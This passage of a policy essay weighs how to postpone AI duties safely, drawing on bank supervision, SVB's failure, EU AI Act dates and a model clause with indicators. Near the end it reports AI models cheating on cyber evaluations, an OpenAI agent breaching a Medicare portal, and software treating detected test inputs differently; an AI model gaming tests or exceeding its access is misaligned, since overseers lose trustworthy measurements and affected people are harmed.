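Lawmakers can combine these designs. If a duty starts only once preparations are finished, a backstop date makes the delay much safer, because the duty then begins on that date even if the preparations are incomplete. Milestones give companies a reason to prepare before the backstop.

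### Prompt corrective action, level by level

The best-tested system of triggers comes from US banking. After the savings and loan crisis, Congress wanted to limit supervisors' freedom to wait, so in 1991 it created prompt corrective action, which requires them to take set steps as a bank's capital falls. Supervisors measure capital with several ratios, the simplest of which compares it with total assets.

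| Level | Capital as a share of assets | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5% or more | No special restrictions |
| Adequately capitalised | 4% to just under 5% | The bank needs the FDIC's permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Under 4% | The bank must submit a plan to restore its capital, stop paying dividends and limit its growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Under 3% | The supervisor must also take stronger steps, such as making the bank sell shares or replace its managers |
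| Critically undercapitalised | 2% or less, on a narrower measure of capital | The supervisor must normally close the bank or take control of it within 90 days |

A bank with $1 billion in assets can no longer freely buy deposits to fund rapid growth once its capital falls to $45 million. At $35 million it has to submit a plan, usually within 45 days, and at $20 million the 90-day period begins. The bank still has some capital then, so in theory the insurer can close it without a loss. At this lowest level, the supervisor can choose another course only if the FDIC agrees and they record their reasons. The supervisor therefore has to justify inaction, whereas thrift supervisors in the 1980s had to justify closing an institution.

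In practice, the steps have often come too late. In 2011, GAO reviewed banks that had failed since 2008 after going through the system for lack of capital. Every one of them had cost the insurance fund money, and the losses, as a share of assets, were about as large as those on failed banks that had never gone through the process. The inspectors general of the Treasury, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve also found that year that supervisors had generally taken the required steps, but too late to rescue most of the banks.

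Capital falls late because a bank may lend carelessly for years before borrowers stop paying, and it may then take months to record the losses. GAO found that other measures, including loan quality and access to cash, helped to predict failure. Cole and White's stricter treatment of bad loans would have identified many failing banks a year or more before they closed. Silicon Valley Bank still counted as well capitalised when it failed in March 2023, so none of the required steps had applied to it. GAO has since urged Congress to consider triggers based on unsafe practices as well as capital.

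The system may still be useful. Supervisors told GAO that it encouraged banks to raise capital and made closures more orderly, and a bank that raised money in time would not appear among the failures these reviews examined. A trigger also depends on the officials who apply it. Japan introduced its own version in April 1998, with lower thresholds than the US one, and its supervisors remained reluctant to close weak banks.

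An AI trigger based on confirmed harm could act too late, as one based on capital can. Hiring software might reject applicants for years before courts confirmed that it discriminated. A trigger should depend on an earlier sign, such as failed tests or rapid growth in use.

### When waiting beats prompt action

Prompt corrective action is based on the idea that a supervisor should act as soon as a bank is in trouble. In *Forbearance and prompt corrective action*, Kocherlakota and Shim (2005) built a model in which the right policy depends on how likely the trouble was beforehand.

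Suppose someone borrows from a bank to open a restaurant and pledges a house as collateral, which the bank can take if the loan isn't repaid. House prices then collapse. The restaurant is as good a business as before, but its owner now has little to lose by refusing to pay. The bank cannot collect enough to repay its depositors, so taxpayers cover the gap. Closing the restaurant would recover some money but destroy a worthwhile business.

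Taxpayers in the model agree to insure depositors only if the premiums they collect in good times cover what they pay out in bad times. If a collapse is unlikely, the premiums are enough, and the supervisor can let every business continue. If a collapse is likely, taxpayers collect premiums too rarely to cover the payouts, and the supervisor has to recover money by closing some businesses.

As an example of the model, a bank lends $100 to a project that grows by 10 percent in each of two periods. If the collateral keeps its value, the bank can collect up to $121. If the collateral's value collapses, the bank can only close the project and recover at most $100. Depositors need $100 on average.

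| Chance of a collapse in each period | Average repayment if no project closes | Best policy in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $109 | Let every project continue |
| 12% | $94 | Close about 60% of a project if the collapse comes in the second period |
| 20% | $77 | Close all of a project after a second-period collapse, and about a third after a first-period one |

With these figures, supervisors should start closing projects after an early collapse only if the chance of a collapse exceeds about 15 percent per period, and they should never close any if it is below about 9 percent. The policy has to be settled in advance, because closing a good restaurant early will look wasteful once house prices have fallen. A supervisor who can still decide then will be tempted to wait, even if taxpayers would never have agreed to insure depositors on those terms.

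Kocherlakota and Shim suggest that Japan's forbearance in the 1990s may therefore have been the right policy. This would be true only if the fall in Japanese land prices had seemed unlikely beforehand, and they do not estimate how likely it was. They also leave out moral hazard. They contrast their result with an earlier model by Shim, in which bankers can secretly put in less effort. In that model, the supervisor should always act promptly, but it should sometimes rescue a bank instead of closing it, choosing between the two at random.

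For AI, the model supports leniency after a real surprise and stricter terms for a problem officials could have predicted. A short extension is reasonable if a fire destroys the only laboratory able to assess a product. Stricter terms are appropriate when a standards body that has already missed two deadlines misses a third, because companies and officials had good reason to expect it. Moral hazard matters more here than in the model, since companies can influence how ready they are.

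### Publishing the distance to the final rule

A long transition can work well if outsiders can see how far companies still have to go. Basel III, the bank standards agreed in 2010, raised the minimum for common equity, the capital that absorbs losses most reliably. The minimum was a percentage of assets weighted by risk, so a risky loan counted for more than a safe one. It was 3.5 percent in January 2013 and 4.5 percent in January 2015. From 2016 an additional buffer rose in steps, bringing the total to 7 percent in January 2019.

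The Basel Committee, the international group of supervisors that wrote the standards, regularly published results for large international banks as if the final rule, due in 2019, already applied. At the end of 2009, these banks had an average ratio of 5.7 percent, and those below 7 percent needed another €577 billion in total to reach it. By the end of 2014, all the large banks in the survey met the 7 percent level, four years before they had to.

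Banks had reasons besides publication to comply early. The committee published totals, but investors also asked individual banks how they measured up to the final rule, and a bank that lagged could look weak. Some national supervisors set earlier deadlines, and European authorities demanded extra capital in 2011. A bank could also raise its ratio by lending less, as the affected Portuguese banks did, so early compliance reduced the credit available to some borrowers. The phase-in shows that companies may comply well before a distant deadline if customers, investors and regulators all want them to, but it doesn't show how much publication contributed.

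An AI regulator could publish the same kind of figure. Suppose the postponed duties for hiring software consist of ten requirements that an inspector can check. Every three months, the regulator could report how many each supplier already meets. Employers could then avoid a supplier that met only two, and lawmakers would know before the deadline whether most suppliers were close to meeting all ten. The count should give more weight to important requirements; otherwise, a supplier could improve its score by meeting the easy ones.

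### How the EU chose fixed dates

The EU considered tying the start of its high-risk duties to readiness but decided against it. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (November 2025) proposed that the duties should begin only after the Commission confirmed that adequate support for compliance was available. They would apply six months after that confirmation to systems in listed areas, such as hiring software, and 12 months after it to AI in regulated products.

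The European Commission argued that this flexibility should be temporary, so it added backstop dates. Without a decision, the duties would have begun on 2 December 2027 for listed areas and 2 August 2028 for products, which are now the fixed dates. A decision could therefore only have brought the duties forward. For hiring software, a decision after 2 June 2027 would have had no effect, because the six-month wait before the duties began would have ended after the backstop.

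The European Commission's draft left the Commission a lot of discretion. Support could include harmonised standards, the Commission's own guidelines, or common specifications, which are technical rules the Commission can adopt itself. The draft did not specify how many of these had to be ready. The Commission could have relied on its guidelines to declare companies ready while they still had no standard for measuring accuracy, or it could have waited for every standard and let the backstop date start the duties.

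#### Why lawmakers wanted certainty

The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects member states' written comments from early 2026, which show why governments objected to an uncertain date. Ireland considered fixed extensions essential for legal certainty. Denmark also supported fixed deadlines, but wanted guidance at least six months before the duties applied. Finland warned that adding other issues to the negotiations could push the new law closer to August 2026, leaving companies too little notice.

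According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament rejected the Commission's mechanism in favour of fixed dates. The European Parliament (2026) adopted the agreed text on 16 June. In Recital 40 of the final regulation, EU lawmakers asked the Commission to have support ready on time, and they also cited legal certainty and the need to avoid further delays. Denmark did not get its six months for all of the guidance, because the part on monitoring systems after sale is due only three months before the duties for hiring software start.

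#### What each version means for the people writing standards

Many of the experts who draft European standards work for companies that will have to follow them. The two versions of the law give those companies different reasons to want a standard early. The table assumes that the Commission would have confirmed readiness on the day the standard was finished.

| Standard for hiring software finished | Start under the Commission's proposal | Preparation time | Start under the final law | Preparation time |
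|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 January 2027 | 2 July 2027 | 6 months | 2 December 2027 | 11 months |
| 2 July 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 5 months | 2 December 2027 | 5 months |

Under the proposal, finishing the standard six months later would have given companies five more months before the duties applied and only one month less to prepare. Under the final law, the same delay would leave them six months less to prepare without postponing the duties. A fixed date therefore gives companies a stronger reason to help finish the standard, provided they believe the date won't change.

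That belief may be weak. EU lawmakers have just moved one fixed date because standards were late, so companies may expect late standards to bring another postponement. A fixed date also delays protection unnecessarily if the standard is finished early. In the table's first row, job applicants wait five months longer for protection than they would have under the Commission's proposal. In practice the EU probably gave up little, because by October 2026 the standards bodies had finished only one of the standards.

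The effect on incentives has limits. Some companies want standards early so they can start selling compliant products, and committees can be slow because their members disagree.

A better design would keep the fixed date and name a substitute for the standard in advance. If the standard were not ready six months before the duties began, companies could follow an interim method published by the regulator. The duties would then start on time, and companies would still have a way to comply. The interim method would have to be reasonably strict, or companies might prefer it to the finished standard.

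### Two conditional delays outside finance

The delays for medical devices and railways tied relief to what each company had done. Both kept essential services running, but their conditions required very different kinds of progress.

#### Medical devices in Europe

The EU adopted stricter rules for medical devices in 2017. Makers of many existing devices needed a new certificate from an approved assessor by May 2024. By October 2022 they had submitted 8,120 applications and received only 1,990 certificates. More than 21,000 old certificates were due to expire between the start of 2023 and the deadline, so hospitals risked losing devices they used every day.

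In March 2023 the EU extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others. To keep the extension, a maker had to apply for certification by 26 May 2024 and sign an agreement with an assessor by 26 September 2024. It also needed a quality management system that met the new rules, and its device could not change significantly or pose an unacceptable risk.

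Applications rose sharply, to more than 20,000 by late 2024, but assessors had issued certificates for fewer than half of them. The conditions led makers to apply but did not speed up certification much. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a broad simplification of the device rules, so some makers may again hope that waiting will make compliance easier. The extension probably prevented shortages, but it is too early to know whether most makers will meet the later deadlines.

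A similar condition for AI would be easy to check, because it would only require confirming that a contract exists. It would make most sense for products that need outside approval. For hiring software, which suppliers can usually assess themselves, a signed contract would be little evidence that the product treated applicants fairly.

#### Train control in the United States

After a head-on collision near Los Angeles killed 25 people in 2008, Congress ordered railways to install positive train control on many lines by the end of 2015. The system automatically stops a train if the driver misses a signal or goes too fast. Railways had to equip locomotives, build trackside equipment and make their systems work on one another's tracks. As the deadline approached, most were far from finished, and several warned that they would have to stop passenger services or shipments of hazardous chemicals.

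In October 2015 Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018 and allowed up to two more years for railways that met certain conditions. To qualify, a railway had to install all the equipment, obtain the radio frequencies it needed and train the necessary staff by the end of 2018. The largest freight railways and Amtrak, the national passenger operator, also had to be running the system by then on more than half of the territory or track where the law required it. Railways had to report their progress, and the Federal Railroad Administration published the results.

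Only four railways had finished by the end of 2018, but the others met the conditions for more time or were allowed to ask for it. On 29 December 2020, the regulator announced that the system was operating on all 57,536 miles of track where the law required it, five years later than Congress first planned.

In December 2017, during the extension, a passenger train near DuPont, Washington, entered a curve at more than twice the speed limit and derailed, killing three passengers. Federal investigators concluded that a working train-control system would have prevented the crash. The success of the final deadline therefore does not show that the extension was harmless, although some railways could not have finished by 2015 under any terms.

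The railway conditions were more demanding than those for medical devices because an inspector could count equipment and run a train to see whether the system worked. Congress also set the terms of the second extension in 2015, so railways knew what they had to finish by 2018 and could not expect more time simply because they were still behind. Railways are easier to inspect than most AI products, but an AI regulator could also require a working feature, such as a way for rejected applicants to reach a human reviewer.

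### When relief becomes a contract

Ending relief can be expensive if officials have promised it to particular companies. In the 1980s, healthy thrifts that took over insolvent ones counted goodwill toward the capital minimum. Congress sharply restricted this practice in 1989, and some of those thrifts immediately fell below the minimum.

Three of them sued the government in a case that reached the Supreme Court as *United States v. Winstar Corp.* In 1981 one of the three, Glendale Federal, had taken over a Florida thrift whose debts exceeded its assets by about $734 million. Glendale stayed open after 1989 by raising private capital, while regulators seized the thrifts belonging to the other two.

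The Supreme Court ruled for the thrifts in 1996. Congress could change the capital rules, but regulators had made contracts about how the thrifts could count goodwill, and the government owed damages for breaking them. There were about 120 similar lawsuits. A trial court awarded Glendale $908.9 million in 1999, but later rulings reduced the award to about $381 million. The litigation lasted well into the 2000s, long after the thrift regulator was abolished.

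In exchange for the government's promise, the thrifts had taken over insolvent ones, which spared the insurance fund an immediate payment. A law that postpones a duty for every AI company does not normally create such a contract, so lawmakers can usually shorten the delay without paying compensation. A deal with a single company is riskier. Suppose a regulator is short of testers and persuades a developer to pay for a public testing laboratory by promising not to enforce a duty against it until 2032. If a serious danger appears in 2029, the developer could argue that ending the relief breaks an agreement it has already paid for.

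Regulators can still cooperate with companies, but they should put the limits on any relief in writing. They should reserve the right to end the relief for safety reasons, state that it creates no claim to compensation, and never offer it in exchange for something else. Companies will value such relief less, but that is a reasonable tradeoff for keeping control of the rule.

### A model clause

The clause below is for a national law that postpones duties for hiring software by 16 months. It follows the same timetable as the hypothetical national authority's work plan, and all its figures are illustrative.

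1. **Reporting.** From the first day of the delay, every supplier must report serious incidents within 15 days and keep the records that its system generates. Every three months it must report how many applicants the system has screened.
2. **Milestones.** A supplier must list its product's shortcomings by the end of month 4, test the product with the authority's interim method by the end of month 12, and correct any serious faults by the end of month 14. If it misses a milestone, the delay ends for that supplier 30 days later.
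3. **Danger trigger.** From month 9, the authority must test a random sample of each product's decisions every three months. If a product exceeds the published error limit, or the authority confirms that a supplier concealed a serious incident, all the postponed duties apply to that supplier after 60 days. If more than a fifth of products exceed the limit, the duties apply to every supplier after 90 days.
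4. **Backstop.** All the duties apply to every supplier from the end of month 16, including for products already on the market. If no official standard is available, suppliers must use the interim method.
5. **Renewal.** The legislature may extend the delay once, by no more than six months, after the authority has published its test results and spending. Paragraphs 1 and 3 continue to apply during an extension. No official may promise a supplier longer relief, and ending the delay gives no right to compensation.

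#### Reporting from day one

Suppliers don't need a technical standard to start reporting on the first day, and the authority can use their reports when it decides whether the delay has gone on too long.

A supplier could cheat by defining a serious incident so narrowly that it never has one. The law should give examples, such as a software fault that rejects every applicant over 50. The authority could also compare reports with complaints from applicants and inspect a few suppliers that report nothing. Penalties for hiding an incident should be larger than any penalty for the incident itself, and they should apply from the first day, because suppliers might otherwise treat reporting as voluntary.

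#### Milestones

The milestones show which suppliers are working towards compliance and which are just waiting. Each milestone covers work a supplier can do with the tools available at the time, so the testing milestone comes three months after the interim method. The relief ends automatically for a supplier that falls behind, so officials do not have to start a dispute with each one.

Suppliers may still meet the milestones in form only. One could submit a vague list of shortcomings, or test its software on applications it knows the software handles well. The authority should choose the test data and repeat some of the tests itself. It will also come under pressure to accept poor work, especially from a large supplier whose customers would complain if the product became illegal. Publishing each supplier's results would make favouritism easier to detect.

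A supplier may also miss a milestone because the authority was late. If the interim method appears two months late, the testing deadline should move by two months, but the backstop should not. Suppliers that contributed to the delay, for example by withholding data the authority needed, should not get the extra time.

#### The danger trigger

The danger trigger lets the duties start early if waiting proves more harmful than expected. It has two levels because one bad product is a reason to act against its supplier, while many suggest that the delay itself was a mistake. Measurements are difficult to choose and depend on the kind of harm, so the error limit here is a placeholder for whatever the authority can measure reliably.

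A trigger based on reported incidents would punish honest suppliers and reward those that hid their problems. The clause therefore relies on the authority's own tests and on proof of concealment. An honest report can lead to an inspection but does not end the delay by itself. The authority has no test method before month 9, so until then it would have to use its ordinary powers to stop a clearly dangerous product.

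A supplier could try to avoid the limit by selling the same software under several names, so that each version made too few decisions to test. The authority should count products that share an underlying system as one. A supplier might also detect the authority's test applications and treat them more carefully, so the sample should come from real decisions.

The authority may be reluctant to activate the industry-wide trigger, because it would be admitting that the delay had failed. Bank supervisors have been similarly slow to act when many banks were weak at once. To reduce this risk, the law could give the testing to an independent body and require it to publish the results on a set date. Some suppliers would still be unable to comply within ninety days and would have to withdraw their products until they could.

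#### The backstop

The backstop prevents an unfinished standard from postponing the duties forever. It also covers products already on the market, unlike the EU's rule for systems that only private employers use. During the EU negotiations, Spain asked for all existing high-risk systems to comply by August 2030, even if their designs had not changed. Spain warned, in comments collected by the Council of the EU, that these systems would otherwise escape effective oversight. Lawmakers did not adopt that date for private employers' systems.

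Covering existing products removes the advantage of rushing one onto the market before the deadline, but it could force employers to replace software suddenly. Suppliers might increase the number of employers affected by signing many new customers in the last few months, then warn that enforcement would disrupt hiring across the country. A limit on growth during the delay would make this tactic less effective. The authority could also tell employers six months ahead which products were unlikely to comply, so they had time to find another.

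#### The limit on renewals

One extension allows for a real surprise, while the six-month limit prevents a short delay from becoming a long one. Without such a limit, each renewal can make the next more likely. Acharya, Lenzu and Wang (2023) modelled this in banking in *Zombie Lending and Policy Traps*. Forbearance can be a sensible response to a large shock, but too much of it encourages lending to zombie firms. Policymakers who keep trying to avoid a short recession can become trapped because ending the support becomes more painful.

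Delaying AI safety obligations could create a similar trap if employers came to depend on noncompliant products. Each extension would add customers who wanted another extension. For this reason, reporting and the danger trigger continue during an extension, and the authority must publish its results before lawmakers vote.

No legislature can prevent a later one from changing the law, so lawmakers can still override this limit. They might also get around it by calling a second extension a transition period, or by adding it to an urgent budget bill that few members want to oppose. The clause could define an extension as any measure that delays the duties or their enforcement, whatever its name, and require a separate recorded vote on each one. Lawmakers could repeal that requirement too, but they would have to do so openly.

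## Watching for signs that a delay should end

A trigger or a limit on renewals is useful only if somebody keeps taking measurements and acts on them. US supervisors took many measurements at Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a Californian bank for technology companies, but did not act in time. SVB failed in March 2023 after growing quickly during a long transition to stricter rules. An AI company whose product spreads while a duty is postponed could be in a similar position.

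### What supervisors knew about Silicon Valley Bank

SVB took deposits from start-ups and their investors and put much of the money into long-term bonds while interest rates were low. When rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value, as thrifts' mortgages had 40 years earlier, and customers began drawing down their deposits. More than 94 percent of those deposits were uninsured, according to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), so customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble.

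On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion the day after. California's bank regulator closed the bank on 10 March. The FDIC later estimated its own loss at about $16.1 billion.

The Federal Reserve, which had been SVB's main federal supervisor, published a review of its own conduct that April. The table draws on that review, including its *Executive Summary*, and on the inspector general's report.

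| When | What supervisors could see | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| From 2017 | SVB broke its own limits on interest-rate risk, on and off | Rated its handling of that risk satisfactory |
| March 2019 | Its deposits came from a few kinds of customer and could leave at short notice | Kept its liquidity, its ability to meet withdrawals, at the top rating until August 2022 |
| 2019 to 2021 | Its assets grew from $71 billion to $211 billion | Moved it to the large-bank programme in February 2021 |
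| November 2021 | It had six weaknesses in how it prepared for withdrawals | Put off its first large-bank ratings |
| From July 2022 | It repeatedly failed its own tests of whether it could survive heavy withdrawals | Downgraded its management in August but rated its liquidity satisfactory |
| 1 December 2022 | Customers had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year | Continued drafting an enforcement agreement |
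| Mid-February 2023 | Staff told the Federal Reserve's board that SVB had "significant safety and soundness risks" | Had still not delivered the agreement when SVB failed |

SVB grew so large under light supervision partly because the rules changed. In 2018 the Federal Reserve raised the size at which a bank entered its large-bank programme from $50 billion in assets to $100 billion, which delayed closer supervision of SVB by at least three years. Even after SVB passed the new threshold, the rules gave it more time to prepare, so its first official stress test, which estimates whether a bank could survive a severe recession, was not due until 2024. Supervisors also avoided asking for the stricter standards early because policymakers had objected to that. Officials who have postponed an AI duty might similarly avoid asking companies about it until it applies.

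Supervision became thinner as SVB grew. Scheduled supervision hours fell by more than 40 percent from 2017 to 2020, partly because of the pandemic. In 2021 the Federal Reserve approved expanding the team from about eight people to 20, but only 15 positions were filled at the end of 2022. The new team considered downgrading the bank in late 2021 but decided it lacked the evidence, since the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory a few months earlier.

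When SVB failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Fifteen dated from 2021 or earlier. Another 15 dated from 2022, when supervisors were spending far more time on the bank, so some of the increase probably came from closer scrutiny. The age of the findings is therefore a clearer warning than their number. SVB had left six weaknesses in its preparations for withdrawals unresolved for 16 months.

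In the *Preface* (2023), Federal Reserve staff acknowledged that they had the benefit of hindsight and finished the review in less than seven weeks. Their explanation is also disputed. They partly blamed looser rules after 2018, whereas *A mea culpa from the Fed on the failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, from the American Action Forum, a US think tank, emphasises inflation and the Federal Reserve's own interest-rate rises. Those rises explain why the bonds lost value, but other banks faced them too and most survived.

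The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* accepts that stricter requirements might not have prevented SVB's failure. But they would have produced an earlier warning with legal force, which SVB's official capital ratio did not. Under the pre-2019 liquidity rule, SVB would have been about 9 percent short of the required cash and easily sold assets in December 2022, and about 17 percent short in February 2023.

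### Growth, deposit rates and examinations in the 1980s

US savings and loans (S&Ls) had shown similar signs four decades earlier. From 1982 to 1985 their assets grew more than twice as fast as those of banks, and in Texas they rose by 117 percent. Some S&Ls grew far faster. American Diversified in California, for example, went from $11 million in assets to $978 million in those three years, according to the FDIC's history of the crisis.

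To grow that fast, an S&L had to offer unusually high interest on deposits. Empire Savings and other Texas S&Ls paid about one percentage point more than banks on fixed-term certificates of deposit. Large certificates made up more than 90 percent of what Empire owed when it failed in 1984. By then high rates could identify a reckless S&L, but they later became less informative because insolvent Texas S&Ls were competing for money, and even healthy banks there had to pay at least half a percentage point extra. That premium peaked in mid-1987, well after S&Ls had made most of the bad loans.

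Examinations of banks and savings and loans (S&Ls) became less frequent just when they were most needed. The FDIC found that the average time between bank examinations rose from 379 days in 1979 to 609 in 1986. For banks with the best rating, it more than doubled, to 845 days. In the S&L district whose supervisors moved to Dallas, the number of examinations fell by a third.

Regulators eventually limited S&Ls' growth. After Empire failed, the Bank Board stopped S&Ls that were short of capital from growing by more than the interest they credited to existing deposits. Other S&Ls needed permission to grow by more than 25 percent a year. These limits quickly slowed the industry's growth, from nearly 20 percent in 1984 to less than 10 percent in 1985, but they could not undo the loans S&Ls had already made.

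An AI regulator could track growth by counting the people a product affects, and its own work by counting inspections. It has no good equivalent of deposit rates, though insurance premiums might one day become one, once insurers price AI risk separately.

### Readings from 2026

The clearest recent measurements are of AI's ability to attack computer systems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures the length of the cybersecurity tasks that a model can complete by itself, based on how long human experts would need. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI reduced the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, and that newer models then exceeded that trend.

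During a 16-month delay, the tasks would become four times as long if their length doubled every eight months, and more than ten times as long if it doubled every 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* notes that the latest jump could be a new trend or a single leap. A government that had based its timetable on the November estimate would have had to reconsider it within three months.

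AISI also lets models attack simulated company networks. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat a small, weakly defended one. In December AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that these two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest network in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

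The December result does not mean these models could break into any company, because AISI had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. But they beat a network that had no deliberately planted way in, and the whole change took eight months, half the length of the EU's longer postponement.

Regulators may also have little time to respond to such a result. AISI found in 2026 that the best models with published weights were four to seven months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months in 2025. It warned that this gap does not predict whether models with published weights will match the closed models' most recent jumps in ability. If they do, a regulator that takes six months to respond may find that anyone can already download a model with the same ability.

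Incident reports can arrive late too. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Officials counting known incidents in July would have missed this breach of their own system, though a single case cannot establish how long companies usually take to report.

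These readings are relevant to duties for advanced models and agents, such as security, incident reporting and human approval of risky actions. They also make the gap in US bank guidance on AI agents harder to defend. They do not justify bringing forward bias tests for hiring software, which need their own measure of harm.

### Ten indicators and what they should start

The table combines signs of the regulator's progress with signs of growing danger, market distortion and political pressure. Its thresholds are untested proposals, and a government should adjust them before the delay begins to suit the duty it is postponing.

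| Indicator | Source | Current reading | Proposed threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Capacity:** standards published | Standards bodies | EU: one by October 2026 | No accuracy standard six months before the duties begin | Publish an interim method and keep the start date |
| **Capacity:** posts filled | Regulator's staff records | EU: about 40 people in the AI Office's safety unit in September 2026; the law sets no target | Under 80% of planned posts filled halfway through the delay | Borrow inspectors from other agencies |
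| **Capacity:** assessments completed | Regulator's inspection records | No regular count | Under half of the planned trial assessments done three months before the end | Hire outside assessors and start with the most widely used products |
| **Hazard:** capability tests | AISI and similar bodies | Hardest simulated network beaten in every completed run, December 2026 | A model usually passes a dangerous-capability test that earlier models failed | Within 30 days, review every postponed duty that would control that ability |
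| **Hazard:** serious incidents | Company reports and the regulator's own checks | No consistent count | Estimated incidents per user double in six months | Inspect the products involved; start the duties early if the rise is widespread |
| **Hazard:** time from incident to report | Dates of incidents and reports | Two to four months for the Medicare breach | More than 15 days for any serious incident | Penalise the company and look for other unreported incidents |
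| **Market:** share of systems exempt | Register of systems in use | No count | More than half of systems would be exempt when the duties begin | Set an end date for the exemption |
| **Market:** concentration | Suppliers' figures on use | No regular count | Largest supplier's share rises by 10 percentage points during the delay | Check whether the delay helped it and, if so, limit its growth |
| **Politics:** second extension sought | Bills and ministry statements | South Korea's grace period has no maximum length | Any request for a second extension | Publish test results and spending before lawmakers vote |
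| **Politics:** duties weakened during the delay | Amendments to the law | Colorado repealed its act; South Korea is drafting amendments | Any proposal to remove a postponed duty | Publish an independent estimate of the protection lost |

Several cells have no figure because nobody has to collect one. A regulator could fill most of them by keeping a register of systems and requiring a short quarterly return from each supplier. The political indicators need no new data, and Colorado's experience suggests taking them seriously.

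Most of the actions would not end the delay, because a single reading can be wrong. Starting every duty early after one false alarm would be expensive, while a review or a few inspections would cost little. Two or more hazard readings above their thresholds would be a much better reason to end the delay.

### How indicators mislead

Bank ratings can warn of trouble too late. The FDIC found that, of the 1,617 banks that failed or needed its help between 1980 and 1994, about 36 percent had held one of the two best ratings two years earlier. About a third of those favourable ratings were more than a year old. Leaving out old ratings reduced the share to 26 percent, so frequent examinations helped but did not solve the problem. Examiners rated a bank's present condition and gave little weight to rapid growth or unstable deposits while the bank was still performing well. A safety score for an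 AI product could have the same weakness if it covered only the current version and current users.

Apparent false alarms were also common. Supervisors classed 4,808 banks as problems in those years, and 73 percent of them either survived or merged without financial help from the FDIC. Some of these warnings may have been mistaken, but others may have worked, because the banks slowed their growth and raised capital. An AI regulator will face the same uncertainty if it acts on a warning and no disaster follows.

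Companies can also improve a risk measurement without reducing the risk. In April 2022 SVB was over its limit for interest-rate risk. Its managers changed their assumptions about how long customers would keep their deposits at the bank, which ended the breach on paper. Later they made their withdrawal tests less demanding. An AI supplier could similarly drop the hardest cases from its bias tests, which is another reason for the regulator to choose the test data and keep some of it secret.

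An AI model may itself cheat on the tests used to evaluate it. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capability. It has also found that giving an agent more computing power during a test changes its measured ability. A higher score may therefore reflect more computing power rather than a more dangerous model. Testers can check by rerunning an older model under the new conditions. They also need harder tests in reserve, because they can't detect further progress with a test that every new model passes.

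Good monitoring can become an excuse for less inspection. The FDIC's *Off-Site Surveillance Systems* recounts that computer analysis of banks' reports helped to justify the cuts in examinations in the early 1980s. But examiners had been checking those reports, so the cuts made the data less reliable. A table of AI indicators based mainly on suppliers' own reports would have the same problem.

Even an accurate warning may not end a delay if nobody has to act on it. SVB's supervisors spent more than seven months on an informal enforcement agreement, partly because they wanted several offices to agree. Staff told the Federal Reserve's reviewers that they had felt pressure to gather more evidence than in the past before acting. Each threshold for an AI delay should therefore have a named official who must act by a set date or publish the reasons for not acting. Somebody outside the regulator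 should also judge its capacity, because internal ratings can be too generous. In 2022, Federal Reserve staff in Washington rated the San Francisco office's supervision of large banks "Strong".

### More incidents or better reporting

Reported AI incidents will probably rise in New York after 1 January 2027, when the state's reporting duty begins, even if AI becomes no more dangerous. A regulator that took the increase as evidence of growing danger would be punishing companies for obeying the law, but a regulator that dismissed it as better reporting might miss a real danger.

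The regulator can tell the two apart by checking a random sample of products for incidents and counting how many of those incidents the companies had already reported. The figures below are invented.

| | First half-year | Second half-year |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents companies reported | 40 | 100 |
| Share of the incidents found in checks that companies had reported | 20% | 50% |
| Estimated total | 200 | 200 |

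The estimated number of incidents is the number of reports divided by the share of incidents reported. Here reports rose by 150 percent because companies reported a larger share of incidents, and the estimated total did not change. If the share had stayed at 20 percent, the second estimate would have been 500 incidents, which might have crossed the hazard threshold.

The estimate needs a reasonably large sample. If the second round of checks found only ten incidents and companies had reported five of them, the true share reported could plausibly be from 24 to 76 percent, which puts the total number of incidents between about 130 and 420. If they had reported 50 out of 100, the total would be between about 170 and 250. The method also assumes that companies are as likely to report the incidents in the sample as any others, and that inspectors can recognise incidents.

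A regulator without enough inspectors can look for clues that take less staff time to check. Severe incidents are harder to hide than minor ones, so if only minor reports rise, reporting has probably improved. The regulator should also count incidents by the date they happened. The Medicare breach, for example, belongs in the figures for June, not September. Recent months will therefore look safer than they were until late reports arrive. Dividing the number of incidents by the number of users shows whether the product has become more dangerous or just more popular.

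### When capacity and hazard both rise

Suppose a government has postponed three duties for 16 months. The duties would require suppliers of AI agents that operate companies' computer systems to report serious incidents, make the agents get human approval before risky actions such as deleting records, and have each agent pass an independent security test. After eight months, the regulator has the following figures, which are invented for this example. The incident rates come from the regulator's own random checks.

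| | Start of the delay | Month 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors in post | 4 | 12 |
| Companies using the agents | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Serious incidents a month per 1,000 companies | 2 | 4 |
| Serious incidents a month | 2 | 12 |
| Monthly incidents per inspector | 0.5 | 1 |

The shortage of inspectors was one reason for the delay, so hiring eight more removes part of that reason, though officials may cite the hires as proof that the delay is working and should run its full course. Incidents have also increased sixfold while the number of inspectors has only tripled, so each inspector now has twice as many to deal with.

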